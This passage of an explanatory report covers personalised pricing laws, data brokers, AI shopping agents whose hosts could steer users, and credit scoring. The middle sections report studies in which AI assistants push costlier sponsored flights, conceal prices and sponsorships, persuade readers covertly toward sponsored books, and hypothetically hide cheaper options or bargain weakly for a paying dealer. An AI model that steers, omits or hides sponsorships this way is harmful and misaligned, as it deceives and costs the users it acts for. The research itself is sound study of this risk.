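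Maryland went further with a law that its governor approved on 28 April 2026 (Maryland General Assembly, 2026). It bars food retailers and delivery services from using personal data to set a higher price for food exempt from sales tax (Maryland Department of Legislative Services, *Fiscal and Policy Note*, 2026). It covers only stores of at least 15,000 square feet (DLA Piper, *Maryland's dynamic pricing crackdown*, 2026). The law took effect on 1 October. Consumer Reports had campaigned for a ban but criticised this one for loopholes and weak enforcement.

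A ban on personalised price increases is hard to apply because it depends on what counts as the ordinary price. ZipRecruiter could have described its range as a $126 price with personal surcharges or a $6,292 price with personal discounts, and customers would have paid the same either way.

New Jersey followed in July with a ban and a one-year freeze on new electronic shelf labels (PYMNTS, *New Jersey Bans Surveillance Pricing and Freezes Digital Shelf Labels*, 2026). The ban covers personal data collected online and through cameras and sensors in shops, though the headline of MediaPost's *New Jersey Bans 'Surveillance Pricing' For Groceries* (2026) suggests that it applies only to groceries, despite the law's broad name, the Fair Price Protection Act. Smalley lists similar bans in Connecticut and Seattle. The New York City Council passed its own on 12 November by 44 votes to 5, with exceptions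 for genuine discounts and loyalty schemes. New York's state legislature sent the governor a ban in June (Campbell, *NY lawmakers vote to ban ‘surveillance pricing,’ but digital price tags survive*, 2026), but she had not signed it by mid-November.

California's Delete Act targets the supply of data. Residents can use a state website, opened in January 2026, to send a single deletion request to every registered broker. Since 1 August, brokers have had to collect new requests at least every 45 days and act on them. The act defines a broker as a business that sells data about people with whom it has no direct relationship. A host has a direct relationship with its users, so a request would remove many brokers' guesses about the hatchback's owner but not the host's preference model.

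There is no federal equivalent. In December 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed that brokers selling data such as income and credit history follow the same rules as credit bureaus, which have legal duties of accuracy and can release files only for certain purposes. It withdrew the proposal in May 2025.

### A broker's file beside a preference model

Data brokers mostly guess what people want from the data they leave behind, and the guesses rarely include the most they would pay. A user may tell a personal agent that limit directly and explain the reasons for it. Agents' preference models should therefore be far more accurate than brokers' profiles, though there seems to be no public test of how well the two predict the same people's limits.

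The difference is smaller for predicting how people would respond to an offer. ZipRecruiter's model predicted responses well enough to raise profits using a dozen facts from a form. A preference model might also be able to tell apart two people who look identical on the form, but so far that is only a plausible guess.

Sellers can also already act on a buyer's immediate needs. The New York City Council cited a whistleblower who said a ride-hailing app charged people more when their phone batteries were low. If that is true, a single reading from a phone revealed a need the app could exploit, as the landlord's email did, at least for one ride. An agent's host would see many more such needs, often days ahead.

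The clearest difference between a data broker and an agent's host is that only the host acts for the person whose data it holds. A broker can sell a dealer the label "financially challenged", but the person it describes still reads the dealer's offer and decides what to reply.

### Who would notice, and who could compete

Brokers leave evidence because they sell widely. The FTC could quote Kochava's public listing and examine X-Mode's contracts, and every client is a potential witness. A host that uses preference models only inside its own business leaves no such evidence. Prices would also be harder to compare. The Instacart study worked because hundreds of people could check the price of the same eggs at the same moment, whereas two owners who sell their cars through agents have different cars, buyers and conversations.

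Testers could get around part of this by opening many accounts and giving each agent the same errand, varying only the financial information it has about its user. If the agents with poorer users kept getting worse deals, that would be a reason to investigate the host. An investigator with legal powers might find this easier than investigating brokers, since the relevant records would be in one company instead of dozens.

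One advantage of wide resale for consumers is that competing sellers can all buy the same data. In the two-shop model by Ali and colleagues, the buyer paid less when both shops knew the buyer's address than when neither did. If a host keeps its preference models to itself or shares them with only one partner, whoever has them gains an advantage that rivals can't buy. A new shop can pay a broker a modest sum for a list of people who might want headphones, but it can't buy what the host knows about how much each of them would pay.

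## How a host can steer choices through the agent

A data broker can sell facts about a car buyer but can't influence which cars the buyer looks at, whereas an agent's host can. Suppose the buyer who would pay up to $1,000 for a hatchback sends an agent to find one, and the agent finds three similar cars. Two private sellers want $700 and $780, and a dealer that pays the host a 5% commission wants $950.

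A host that favours the dealer can have the agent leave the cheaper cars off the list. It can also have the agent list all three but dwell on the private cars' mileage and the dealer's recent service. Or it can make the agent bargain less hard, so that the agent pays $950 to a dealer who would have taken $850. Buying the dealer's car instead of the cheapest one costs the user $250 and earns the host $47.50, so the user can lose several times what the host gains.

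The host could do all this without reading the preference model, as in the earlier case where an agent with a sealed model sold the car for $440. Reading the model makes steering safer for the host, because it shows that $950 is within the buyer's limit, that the buyer dreads breakdowns and will care about a service record, and that they rarely ask for a second quote. With access to millions of models, a host could steer only the users who are least likely to check.

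### Steering a choice and changing a preference

In this example the buyer still wants a reliable car at a low price, but gets a worse deal because the agent hides options or describes them in a biased way. A host might also change what the buyer wants. Someone might at first be happy with any car that starts, but over weeks of chats the agent could convince them that they need a newer one with a good sound system.

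One way to tell whether an agent overrode a buyer's preferences or changed them is to show the buyer everything afterwards, including who paid whom. If the buyer wishes they had taken the $700 car, the agent steered them against their existing preferences. If they still want the more expensive one, their preferences may have changed, or they may have learned something true about cheap cars. People change one another's tastes all the time, and a user may be grateful to an agent that got them into jazz. The change is more troubling when it serves a sponsor the user doesn't know about.

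Steering can also distort the preference model, because an agent learns from what its user buys. After the agent has ordered a sponsored coffee three times, the model may record that the user likes that brand. A user who inspects the model would then find a preference that looks like their own.

### Booking a flight with a sponsored assistant

Language models are quite easy to steer. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Princeton and the University of Washington, tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants. Each could recommend a cheaper flight or one that cost nearly twice as much, from an airline that paid the booking company a commission. The instructions suggested giving priority to the sponsoring airlines but left the decision to the model. The researchers chose the sponsors at random each time, so a preference for particular airlines couldn't explain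 the results. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user.

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight over half the time. The average rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude Opus 4.5.

The models also recommended the sponsored flight more often to users who seemed well off. Each request contained details, such as the user's occupation, that hinted at their wealth. On average, models recommended the sponsored flight 64.1% of the time to users who seemed privileged and 48.6% of the time to those who seemed disadvantaged. This is close to personalised pricing, because the models used those hints to pick out people who could bear a higher price, though it may also look considerate, since the extra cost hurts a rich traveller less. When Wu and colleagues stated the commission, at 1%,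 10% or 20% of the fare, its size had no consistent effect, so the models seemed to respond more to the request to favour sponsors than to the money at stake.

In a second test, the user asked to book a particular flight with an airline that wasn't a sponsor. Every model brought up a sponsored alternative at least some of the time, and Grok 4.1 Fast always did. The researchers found no false statements about fares, flight times or stopovers, but they found many omissions, which an audit that looked only for lies would have missed. Models that mentioned the sponsored flight concealed prices in 21% of cases on average and the sponsorship in 65%. Claude Opus 4.5 hardly ever praised the sponsored flight over the one the user wanted, but it almost never disclosed the sponsorship.

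These percentages show how often models follow a hint, but a real host could give firm orders or train a model to sell. A host could also tell the model to act only in the customer's interest. With that instruction, many of the models recommended the more expensive flight less often, though few stopped completely, and GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often still recommended it more than 90% of the time. A host's assurance that it has told its agent to put the user first is therefore weak evidence that the agent does so, until someone has tested its behavior.

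Users can partly defend themselves by first asking the agent for a neutral comparison table. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the flight test on ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, but only 1.0% of the time when the user asked for the table first. For the OpenAI models, the rate fell from 53.0% to zero.

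The table worked because the model could see both flights and had to compare their prices. It would not help against a host that removes the cheaper flight before the agent sees it, and someone who sends an agent to buy printer ink isn't there to ask for a table. Comparison also doesn't help when every option is bad. In another test, a user in financial distress asked for help and the assistant had instructions to promote payday lenders. The open-weight models promoted such loans in 95.8% of trials, and the OpenAI models did so in all 200.

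### Choosing a book with a chatbot that sells

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested whether people follow such recommendations. In the experiment, 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a Kindle book to receive afterwards, some using an ordinary search page and others talking to a chatbot. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so people unaffected by the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

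| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

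The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were promoted, averaged across participants. Anyone who noticed no promotion scored zero. Moving sponsored books up the list made little difference, but having a chatbot argue for them made a large one. The labels reduced sponsored choices only slightly, and chance could explain the reduction. Results were similar for all five models in the experiment.

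It is less clear that the participants lost much. They could swap their book for $1, and about a third kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the three groups that faced persuasion and by 1.2 points in the search group. Most people therefore stood by their choice. The chatbot may mainly have moved them between books they would have liked about equally, which is easy to do in a large catalogue. But preferring a book to a dollar doesn't show that they preferred it to the one they would otherwise have found. People might also resist the advice more if it could cost them $250.

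### How much personal data adds to persuasion

Salvi and colleagues didn't vary what the chatbot knew about each reader, so their experiment can't show whether a preference model would have helped the chatbot. AI is already about as persuasive as people, according to two reviews cited in Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026), one of which covers 121 randomized trials. Results differ on how much more persuasive AI becomes with personal data.

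In 2025, Francesco Salvi and colleagues published an experiment in which GPT-4 debated social and political questions with people online. According to a summary by Maier and colleagues, GPT-4 beat human debaters by a factor of roughly 1.8 when it had personal information about its opponent, but did not clearly beat them without it. This suggests that knowing a few facts, such as age and political affiliation, helped GPT-4 a lot.

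A much larger study from the same year, by Kobi Hackenburg and co-authors, tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one percentage point to the average shift in opinion. Training a model to be persuasive, or prompting it to use more facts, had a much larger effect.

The second result deserves more weight because it covers many more people and models. But both studies concern political opinions, and both gave the persuader thin personal data, the sort a broker might sell, rather than years of someone's chats. A chatbot with access to chats that mention a user's overdue rent might find an argument that a list of demographic facts would not suggest, though this remains to be shown.

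A host that wants to sell things may gain more from using a preference model to target its offers than to tailor its arguments. A chatbot that argued for randomly chosen books already persuaded most readers. A preference model would let the host choose which product to push, to whom, at what price and on which day.

### What ads in assistants use

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026 (OpenAI, *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). The ads may appear to adults on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan. By 21 October, ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

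If a user has ad personalisation and memory switched on, ChatGPT can use its stored memories and the user's latest conversations to choose these ads, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*. Users can stop it from using past chats and memory for ads, or switch off personalisation, and will then see ads based on the current chat. Personalised ads were not initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* reported in late August that memory played no part "at least not yet", which probably describes a region where personalisation had not begun.

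OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists connected apps such as Gmail among the sources of memories, so a memory drawn from a landlord's email could in principle influence an ad, unless OpenAI filters such memories out. The company does keep ads away from sensitive topics, including health and politics.

OpenAI promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and it has built the ad system separately from the one that generates answers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how one language model interprets the chat and nominates ads, an auction sets their placement and price, and another model writes a neutral introduction. The labeled ad appears below the answer. Advertisers get total views and clicks, but not the chats or memories.

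This design differs sharply from the flight and book experiments, where the same model both advised and sold. Advertisers can't influence the answer or see the conversation, but the model used by OpenAI's own advertising business still has to read it. OpenAI already earns money from central visibility this way, though the influence is mild because the user can ignore the ad.

Some information about users may still get out. Rijo (2026) reports in *StackAdapt lets advertisers retarget ChatGPT ad viewers on CTV and display* that an advertising company offers to show further ads on television and websites to people who have seen a ChatGPT ad. How the company matches a view to a person remains unexplained. If the matching works, it could reveal something about a conversation, because someone who saw a mattress ad had probably been asking about mattresses.

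New ad formats may also make it harder for users to tell an adviser from a seller. In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, which a user can talk to after clicking an ad. The advertiser sees only the messages the user sends to its agent. But a user who is used to confiding in ChatGPT is then talking to the seller's agent inside the same product.

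Other companies differ in whether they use conversations for advertising. Gemini chats and Muse conversations are not used for advertising, but Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its separate chatbot, Meta AI, to choose the ads and posts they see. The practice is older than any of these agents. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) noted that Microsoft's Copilot and Quora's Poe already personalised ads with chat history.

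### The intention economy

Yaqub Chaudhary and Jonnie Penn, researchers at the University of Cambridge, see such advertising as the start of a larger change. *Beware the Intention Economy* (2024) argues that companies which used to sell access to people's attention will come to sell access to their intentions. An assistant learns in conversation what someone plans to do, often before they have settled on it. The company can then sell that information to whoever wants to influence the outcome, and the assistant can nudge the plan in the buyer's favour. The writer Doc Searls had earlier used the phrase "intention economy" more hopefully, for a market in which customers announce what they want and sellers compete to supply it, which is close to what Krier hopes agents will do.

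The first step in their argument has already happened. OpenAI states that its ad system considers the "context and intent" of a conversation. The second has partly happened, since advertisers bid to appear when a user has a certain intention, but OpenAI does not sell them the conversation. Search engines have auctioned ads beside queries for more than twenty years, so selling ads this way isn't new, but a long chat about a kitchen renovation reveals far more about a user than a search for "kitchen tiles".

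There is much less evidence for the last step, in which assistants shape intentions. The book experiment shows that a chatbot can settle which book someone picks after they have decided to pick one, but not that it can make people want books or alter their plans over months. The thesis therefore accurately describes how intentions are collected, but its claim that assistants manufacture them is still a prediction.

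### Would users notice a worse agent?

In December 2025, Anthropic ran a marketplace in which agents traded its employees' belongings (Anthropic, *Project Deal*, 2026). Its model Claude interviewed 69 volunteers for less than ten minutes each about what they would buy and sell and at what prices. Each volunteer's agent then had $100 to spend and negotiated in the office's messaging system without consulting its owner. In the run that counted, the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people brought in the goods and exchanged them.

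The company also ran three other versions of the market to gather data. The real run and one other used only Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest, without knowing it.

Opus, the stronger model, got better prices than Haiku. Across the four runs, an Opus seller earned on average $2.68 more than a Haiku seller for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was $12, so these are large differences. A broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $38 through Haiku and $65 through Opus. In the mixed runs, people with Opus also completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku.

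Participants then rated the deals from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku averaged 4.06. Twenty-eight participants had Haiku as their agent in one mixed run and Opus in the other. Of these, 17 ranked the Opus bundle higher and 11 the Haiku bundle, without knowing which model was which. A split like this could easily arise by chance.

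The test had so few people that it could have missed a moderate ability to tell the difference, and colleagues trading ping-pong balls may not be very critical. Still, it makes sense that they would miss the gap, since the bike's owner sees $38 for something broken and can't know about the $65.

Project Deal tested capability, not disloyalty; Haiku was working for its owner but bargained less well. A disloyal agent that gave away $27 on the bike would leave the same evidence, a finished sale at a plausible price. A disloyal agent might be harder to catch than a weak one because it could also supply a convincing excuse, but it might be easier to catch if the losses always benefited the same company and someone compared many users' deals.

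Users who told their agents to negotiate aggressively did not get significantly better prices once Anthropic adjusted for their higher asking prices. The choice of model mattered more than the user's instructions, and in a commercial service the host usually makes that choice. A host could therefore weaken some users' bargaining just by giving them a cheaper model, and an investigator would find no instruction telling the agent to act against its user.

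### When trust pays

*The Next Paradigm Is User-Centric Agent, Not Platform-Centric Service* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) goes too far in arguing that a model a platform optimises for profit cannot also be a user's trusted agent. A host funded by subscriptions profits from good service, and a host that cheats its users risks losing them. OpenAI calls trust its "North Star" and states that it puts trust ahead of revenue.

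A rough calculation shows when that incentive is enough. Suppose a user brings in $5 a month in profit and would otherwise stay for three years, so losing them costs the host $180. Steering that user's purchases would earn another $4 a month. The host comes out ahead if the chance that the user notices and leaves is below about 2.2% a month, since 2.2% of $180 is $4. In general, steering pays when

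gain per month > chance per month of detection and departure × value of keeping the user

A large, well-known host has more reason to be careful than this sum accounts for, because the risk of a scandal that drives away many users at once adds to its expected loss.

The incentive works best where users can judge the quality of what they get, come back often and can easily leave. Someone who asks an agent to book a restaurant every week will soon notice if the food is bad. The incentive works badly for a car sale, a mortgage or an insurance policy, which people arrange rarely and find hard to judge even afterwards. It also weakens as an agent gathers knowledge its user would be sorry to lose.

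Measures of user satisfaction and trust would not reveal hidden steering. In the book experiment, people who talked to a chatbot were more satisfied than those who used the search page, including the groups the chatbot was steering. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that ads had had "no impact on consumer trust metrics", and in August that its measures of trust had remained strong. Those results are reassuring only about labelled ads, which users can see.

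A host that fears for its reputation may also steer more discreetly. When Salvi and colleagues told the chatbot to conceal its intent, it still sold sponsored books to 40.7% of people, and the detection score fell by about half.

A host's incentive to steer choices depends on how it earns money. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put ad revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion in August, when more than a billion people used ChatGPT each week. That is less than a dollar a year per weekly user, hardly enough to justify risking a subscriber's trust. By comparison, the dealer's commission on one hatchback was $47.50. Hosts that take a share of purchases, as Meta is considering for Muse, would have far more to gain each time they steered a choice.

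A host also doesn't have to treat all purchases alike. It could shop honestly for groceries, because users see the receipt every week, while taking commissions on loans, because users can't tell a good offer from a mediocre one. Years of honest grocery shopping would then make users more willing to accept the loan.

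## Credit scoring as a central file on individuals

Whoever offers that loan will probably check the user's credit file first. American credit bureaus hold files on most adults, and lenders, landlords, insurers and employers have used those files for decades. Credit scoring is therefore the longest test so far of what happens when a few companies can read records on so many people.

### How a file becomes a number

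Suppose someone misses a credit card payment and a rent payment. After about a month, the card company reports the missed card payment to the national credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. Most landlords don't report rent, so the bureaus may never learn about the missed rent unless the landlord passes the debt to a collection agency.

A scoring company supplies the formula that turns the file into a number. Its statisticians take a large sample of old files, check which borrowers later fell far behind on a debt, and work out which entries best predicted that. Scores usually run from 300 to 850, and people with higher scores are less likely to default. FICO says nearly all US lenders use its scores. It keeps the formula secret but publishes the approximate weight of five factors.

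| Factor | Weight | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 35% | Late and missed payments, bankruptcies, debts in collection |
| Amounts owed | 30% | Balances and the share of available credit in use |
| Length of credit history | 15% | How long the borrower has had credit |
| New credit | 10% | Recent applications and new accounts |
| Credit mix | 10% | The range of cards, instalment loans and mortgages |

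The prediction directly affects the price of a loan. Suppose a lender charges just enough interest to cover its losses, and borrowers who default repay nothing. On a one-year loan, it would charge about 2% interest to people with a 2% chance of default and about 11% to people with a 10% chance. These rates are based on what each borrower is likely to cost the lender, not on the most they would pay.

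### From shopkeepers' lists to national files

In the nineteenth century, shopkeepers gave credit mainly to customers they knew. As towns grew, merchants began to share lists of who paid their bills. In 1899 two brothers in Atlanta, Cator and Guy Woolford, turned such lists into a business that later became Equifax. Local bureaus across the country did similar work, and some also kept newspaper cuttings and neighbours' gossip about a person's drinking or marriage. From the 1960s, computers lowered the cost of combining files, and a few national companies absorbed most of the local bureaus. FICO introduced a general-purpose score based on bureau files in 1989.

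The old credit files were in some ways more like an agent's preference model than modern credit reports are, because they described people's characters and troubles as well as their debts.

### Beyond lending

Other businesses soon found uses for the files. Landlords screen tenants with them and insurers use them to set premiums, so in most states a careful driver who falls behind on a credit card can end up paying more for car insurance. About 60% of employers surveyed in 2010 checked the credit of at least some applicants, according to Friedberg, Hynes and Pattison (2021), in *Who Benefits from Bans on Employer Credit Checks?*

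In *The Scored Society*, the legal scholars Citron and Pasquale (2014) see credit scores as one case of a wider practice of rating people as borrowers, workers, tenants and customers. They warn that secret formulas can "launder biased and arbitrary data into powerfully stigmatizing scores". They want regulators to test scoring systems, and they want people to have a real chance to challenge decisions based on them.

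*Classification situations*, by the sociologists Fourcade and Healy, describes how scoring opened the credit market to people whom lenders used to turn away, but also let lenders rank those people and charge them different rates. As other markets adopted the scores, advantages and disadvantages began to accumulate. Someone with a low score pays more for a loan, which makes the next payment harder to meet, and a missed payment lowers the score that a landlord will see. Fourcade and Healy suggest that such rankings may now be "the engine of modern class situations". It is hard to say how much of this disadvantage the score itself causes, since people who are short of money would have trouble renting a flat anyway.

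Scores also change how people behave. Experian's *What's the Most Important Factor of Your Credit Score?* advises borrowers who want the best scores to use less than 10% of the limit on each card. Someone with a $3,000 limit would keep the balance under $300, even if they could easily repay $1,000. Lenders want some of this effect, because people who worry about their score have a reason to pay on time. But borrowers also learn habits that raise their score without making them more likely to repay, such as keeping open an old card they no longer want.

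Borrowers can't easily opt out. The bureaus' customers are mostly lenders, and people can't remove their file from a bureau they distrust. They can freeze it, which stops most new lenders from seeing it, but the bureau keeps collecting information about them. Someone who avoids credit may have no score, which can also count against them.

Competition between scores may not help much either. The federal housing regulator opened the mortgage market further to VantageScore, a rival to FICO's score, as Sinnock (2026) reported in *Pulte: 'cartel-like' bureaus should cut costs, eyes bi-merge*. But the three bureaus own VantageScore, and the National Consumers League objects in *Urgent Need for Legislation to Address Credit Bureau Monopolies and Market Manipulation* (2026) that they could then control the data, the scoring model and the price.

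### How often the files are wrong

In 2012 the FTC reported on a study in which 1,001 randomly selected people reviewed their credit reports from all three bureaus with a trained helper. Mithal, an FTC official, later gave the exact counts to a Senate subcommittee. Of the participants, 262 (26%) found and disputed a possible error serious enough to affect their credit standing. The bureaus changed at least one report for 206 people, or 21% of everyone in the study. Scores changed for 129 people (13%), and 5% of participants moved into a better risk tier, so the errors had probably made borrowing more expensive for them. According to the FTC, one person in 250 had a score change of more than 100 points.

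The study counted any change after a dispute as proof of an error. This may overstate how common errors are, since a bureau can also remove an entry because the lender failed to confirm it. But even 5% of the around 200 million Americans with credit files is about 10 million people.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) received 6.6 million complaints about financial companies in 2025, up from 3.2 million in 2024 (Berry, 2026, *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse*). The National Consumers League says that people complain about the credit bureaus more than any other companies. The CFPB says that credit-repair firms and social media influencers have abused its complaint system, so the increase doesn't show that credit files have become less accurate.

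### Who gains when a bad mark disappears

*Bad Credit, No Problem?* (Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2019) studies what a bad mark on a credit file does to someone by looking at what happens when credit bureaus remove it. Bureaus remove a bankruptcy after seven years for people who filed under Chapter 13 of the bankruptcy code, which involves a repayment plan, and after ten years for people who filed under Chapter 7, which doesn't. The Chapter 7 filers therefore show what would have happened to the Chapter 13 filers if the mark had stayed.

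Removing it raised scores by only 9 points, from an average of 594. Three years later, though, credit card limits were $1,328 higher than they would otherwise have been, an increase of almost half. Card debts also rose by $781. The share of people with a mortgage rose by 2 percentage points within a year, from 41%.

Using tax records on 3.5 million people, Dobbie and colleagues found that the effect on jobs was tiny, ruling out a rise in employment of more than 0.4 percentage points. The likely reason is that an old bankruptcy gives employers almost no useful information. People whose bankruptcy had just disappeared from view were about as likely as other workers to keep their jobs. They were still more likely than others with similar scores to miss card payments, so the record remained useful to lenders.

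More recent marks on a credit report may matter more to employers. Friedberg and colleagues studied US states that banned most employers from checking credit. After the bans, the job-finding rate of unemployed people who had recently had trouble paying their bills rose 28% relative to that of similar people in other states. On average, they found work about seven weeks sooner and earned an extra $3,700.

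The bans seem to have hurt other people. Bartik and Nelson (2025), in *Deleting a Signal*, found that they lowered the job-finding rate of Black job-seekers by 3 percentage points and raised the job-loss rate of newly hired Black workers by 4 points. They argue that interviews and other screening tools were much less reliable for Black applicants than for white ones. A good credit report could correct an employer's low estimate of a Black applicant, and the bans removed that evidence. *No More Credit Score*, a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, found that employers asked for more education and experience instead. Employment rose in the neighbourhoods with the lowest scores, but results were worse for Black workers, people under 22 and those whose scores were low but not the lowest.

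These findings can all be true because the groups overlap only partly. Friedberg and colleagues found no significant change in employment overall, and they had too few Black job-seekers in their data to check Bartik and Nelson's result.

Deleting information from loan decisions can also reduce credit for people with clean records. In 2012 Chile made its credit bureaus stop reporting the defaults of about 2.8 million people. Andrés Liberman and co-authors found that, among poorer borrowers with short credit histories, lenders then distinguished less between those who had defaulted and those who hadn't. Those who had defaulted could borrow more, those who hadn't could borrow less, and total borrowing fell by about 3.5%. *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets* examines a similar change in the United States, where bureaus removed public records other than bankruptcies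 from credit reports in 2017. People who had such a record removed became 1.2 percentage points more likely to have a credit card a year later. Among people who had never had such a record, credit moved away from groups in which these records had been common.

### Would the Fair Credit Reporting Act cover a preference model?

Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act in 1970, when bureaus still kept much of the gossip. The act lets a bureau release a report only for permitted purposes, such as a decision about credit, insurance, a job or a tenancy. People can see their own file and dispute its contents, and the bureau must then investigate. A lender or employer who turns someone down because of a report must tell them so and name the bureau that supplied it. Lenders generally also have to notify people who get worse loan terms because of their report, or show them their score. Citron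 and Pasquale point out that these rules cover credit histories but largely don't regulate how companies calculate scores.

Whether the act covers a company depends mainly on the purpose for which it supplies information. Mithal describes how FTC staff posed as customers of dozens of information brokers. Ten seemed willing to sell data for decisions about hiring, credit or insurance without following the act, and the agency warned them. The act might not have covered the same data sold for another purpose.

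Most uses of a preference model would probably fall outside the act too. A host that reads the $400 limit and has its own agent accept a low offer hasn't supplied a report to anyone. If it sold the figure to a car dealer, the dealer would use it to choose a price, not to decide whether the owner qualified for credit, insurance or a job. The act would be much more likely to apply if the host sold a lender a summary of how the owner handles money, though the host might still rely on an exemption for companies that share only information from their own dealings with a customer. Its case for the exemption would be weaker for anything it had learned from the landlord's email.

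A lawsuit against Eightfold, which sells software that ranks job applicants, could help settle when a software vendor counts as a consumer reporting agency. The plaintiffs allege that Eightfold compiles data from sources such as social media profiles and gives employers what amount to "hidden" consumer reports, according to Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over 'Hidden' Reports on Job Applicants* (2026). In April, Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it makes software for employers' internal use and is not a reporting agency, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). A company that hosts personal agents could similarly argue that it provides software and is not a reporting agency.

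The CFPB's abandoned proposal to hold data brokers to the same rules as credit bureaus would have made this defence harder. Kuehn, Nicholls and Sarvadi (2026), in *Fair Credit Reporting Act Regulatory Update*, explain that data on someone's credit history, debt payments or income tier would have counted as a consumer report whatever the seller meant it for. Other data would have counted if the buyer used them for a purpose the act covers, even if the seller hadn't expected it. A host that sold its users' income tiers to shops would probably have come under the act. The CFPB withdrew the proposal, citing a change of policy and doubts about its legal authority (*Protecting Americans From Harmful Data Broker Practices (Regulation V)*, 2025). In May 2025 it also withdrew guidance that had applied the act to algorithmic scores for hiring.

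Enforcement has also weakened. Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026) counts six credit-reporting cases that the CFPB dropped after the change of administration, and describes the agency's rulemaking and enforcement in this field as largely suspended.

States may not be able to fill the gap. The CFPB's *Fair Credit Reporting Act Preemption of State Laws* (2025) sets out the agency's view that the federal act overrides state laws on broad areas of credit reporting. Courts don't have to accept that view, but if they do, states would have more freedom to regulate preference models that fall outside the federal act than those within it.

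### A record of debts and a record of wants

Credit scores are standardized, so a borrower with a score of 640 can find out what rates other people with that score pay, and rival lenders can buy the same score and compete for the borrower. A preference model may be readable only by its host. If so, its user cannot compare terms with similar users, and rivals cannot use the model to compete for that user.

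Errors about debts are also easier to dispute than errors about preferences, because records such as bank statements can settle them. A statement can show that the hatchback's owner paid the card on time. The owner would struggle to prove what they would have accepted for the car last Thursday, and that figure may have changed by the time anyone investigates.

The act's emphasis on accuracy fits preference models poorly for another reason. A false entry in a credit report can cost a borrower money, and correcting it usually helps, but an accurate limit price in a preference model can harm the owner. If the owner is selling to a dealer who can read the model, they are worse off when it correctly puts the lowest price they would accept at $400 than when it wrongly puts it at $600.

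The evidence from Chile also applies only partly to preference models. Lenders who can't see past defaults have to spread the expected losses over everyone who looks similar. A dealer who can't see the owner's limit loses a bargaining advantage, but hiding the limit doesn't make anyone else more expensive to serve. Preference models contain both kinds of information. If Krier's insurer couldn't see what its customers eat, those with healthy diets would pay more, much as deleting defaults in Chile hurt borrowers who had repaid their loans.

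Lenders usually update credit files about once a month, which is too slow to catch most sudden needs. A mortgage application, however, appears in the file at once, and bureaus sell alerts about it, known as trigger leads, to competing lenders. Bureaucracy Times' *Mortgage Trigger Leads After HPPA* (2026) cites an estimate by congressional auditors that these alerts helped at most 3.5% of homebuyers. The Homebuyers Privacy Protection Act, in force since March 2026, restricts the sales but still allows some. A personal agent could learn that its user wanted to buy a house months before any application.

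Employers need an applicant's written permission to obtain a credit report, and people who want the job have a strong reason to give it. A landlord could similarly ask an applicant for a personal agent's summary of how the applicant manages money, and an applicant who refused might not get the apartment. The Fair Credit Reporting Act might not apply if the applicant sent the summary themselves.

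## China's social credit experiments and state access to private profiles

A Chinese court can stop someone who ignores its judgment from buying a plane ticket anywhere in the country. The ban is part of China's social credit system, a collection of files, lists and local schemes. Many people abroad imagine that the government gives every citizen a single score and adjusts it as it watches them, but Jeremy Daum, a Yale legal scholar who translates Chinese law, explained in China Law & Policy's *What's the T on China's Social Credit System?* (2018) that no such score exists. The system shows how much a state can do to people while knowing very little about what they want.

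### The plan of 2014

The social credit system grew out of attempts in the early 1990s to help banks lend to people with no credit history, according to *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, a report by MERICS, a German institute that studies China. After 2011, officials came to see the system as a remedy for much broader problems, including food scandals, fraud and corruption.

In June 2014 the State Council made this ambition official policy in its *Planning Outline for the Construction of a Social Credit System (2014-2020)*. The government would keep credit records on everyone and share them between departments, and people who broke trust would "meet with difficulty at every step".

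Vincent Brussee argues in *China's social credit score* that the main blueprints never mentioned large-scale scoring of individuals. The 2014 plan contains no single score for everyone, but it comes closer to large-scale scoring than he suggests. It calls for credit rankings of teachers, doctors, lawyers and journalists, among others, and for a recorded "credit rank" based on people's online behavior. Practice fell well short of the plan. In late 2018, Horsley noted in *China's Orwellian social credit score isn't real* that most people were unlikely to be in the database unless they ran a business or had borrowed money, broken the law or defaulted on a court judgment.
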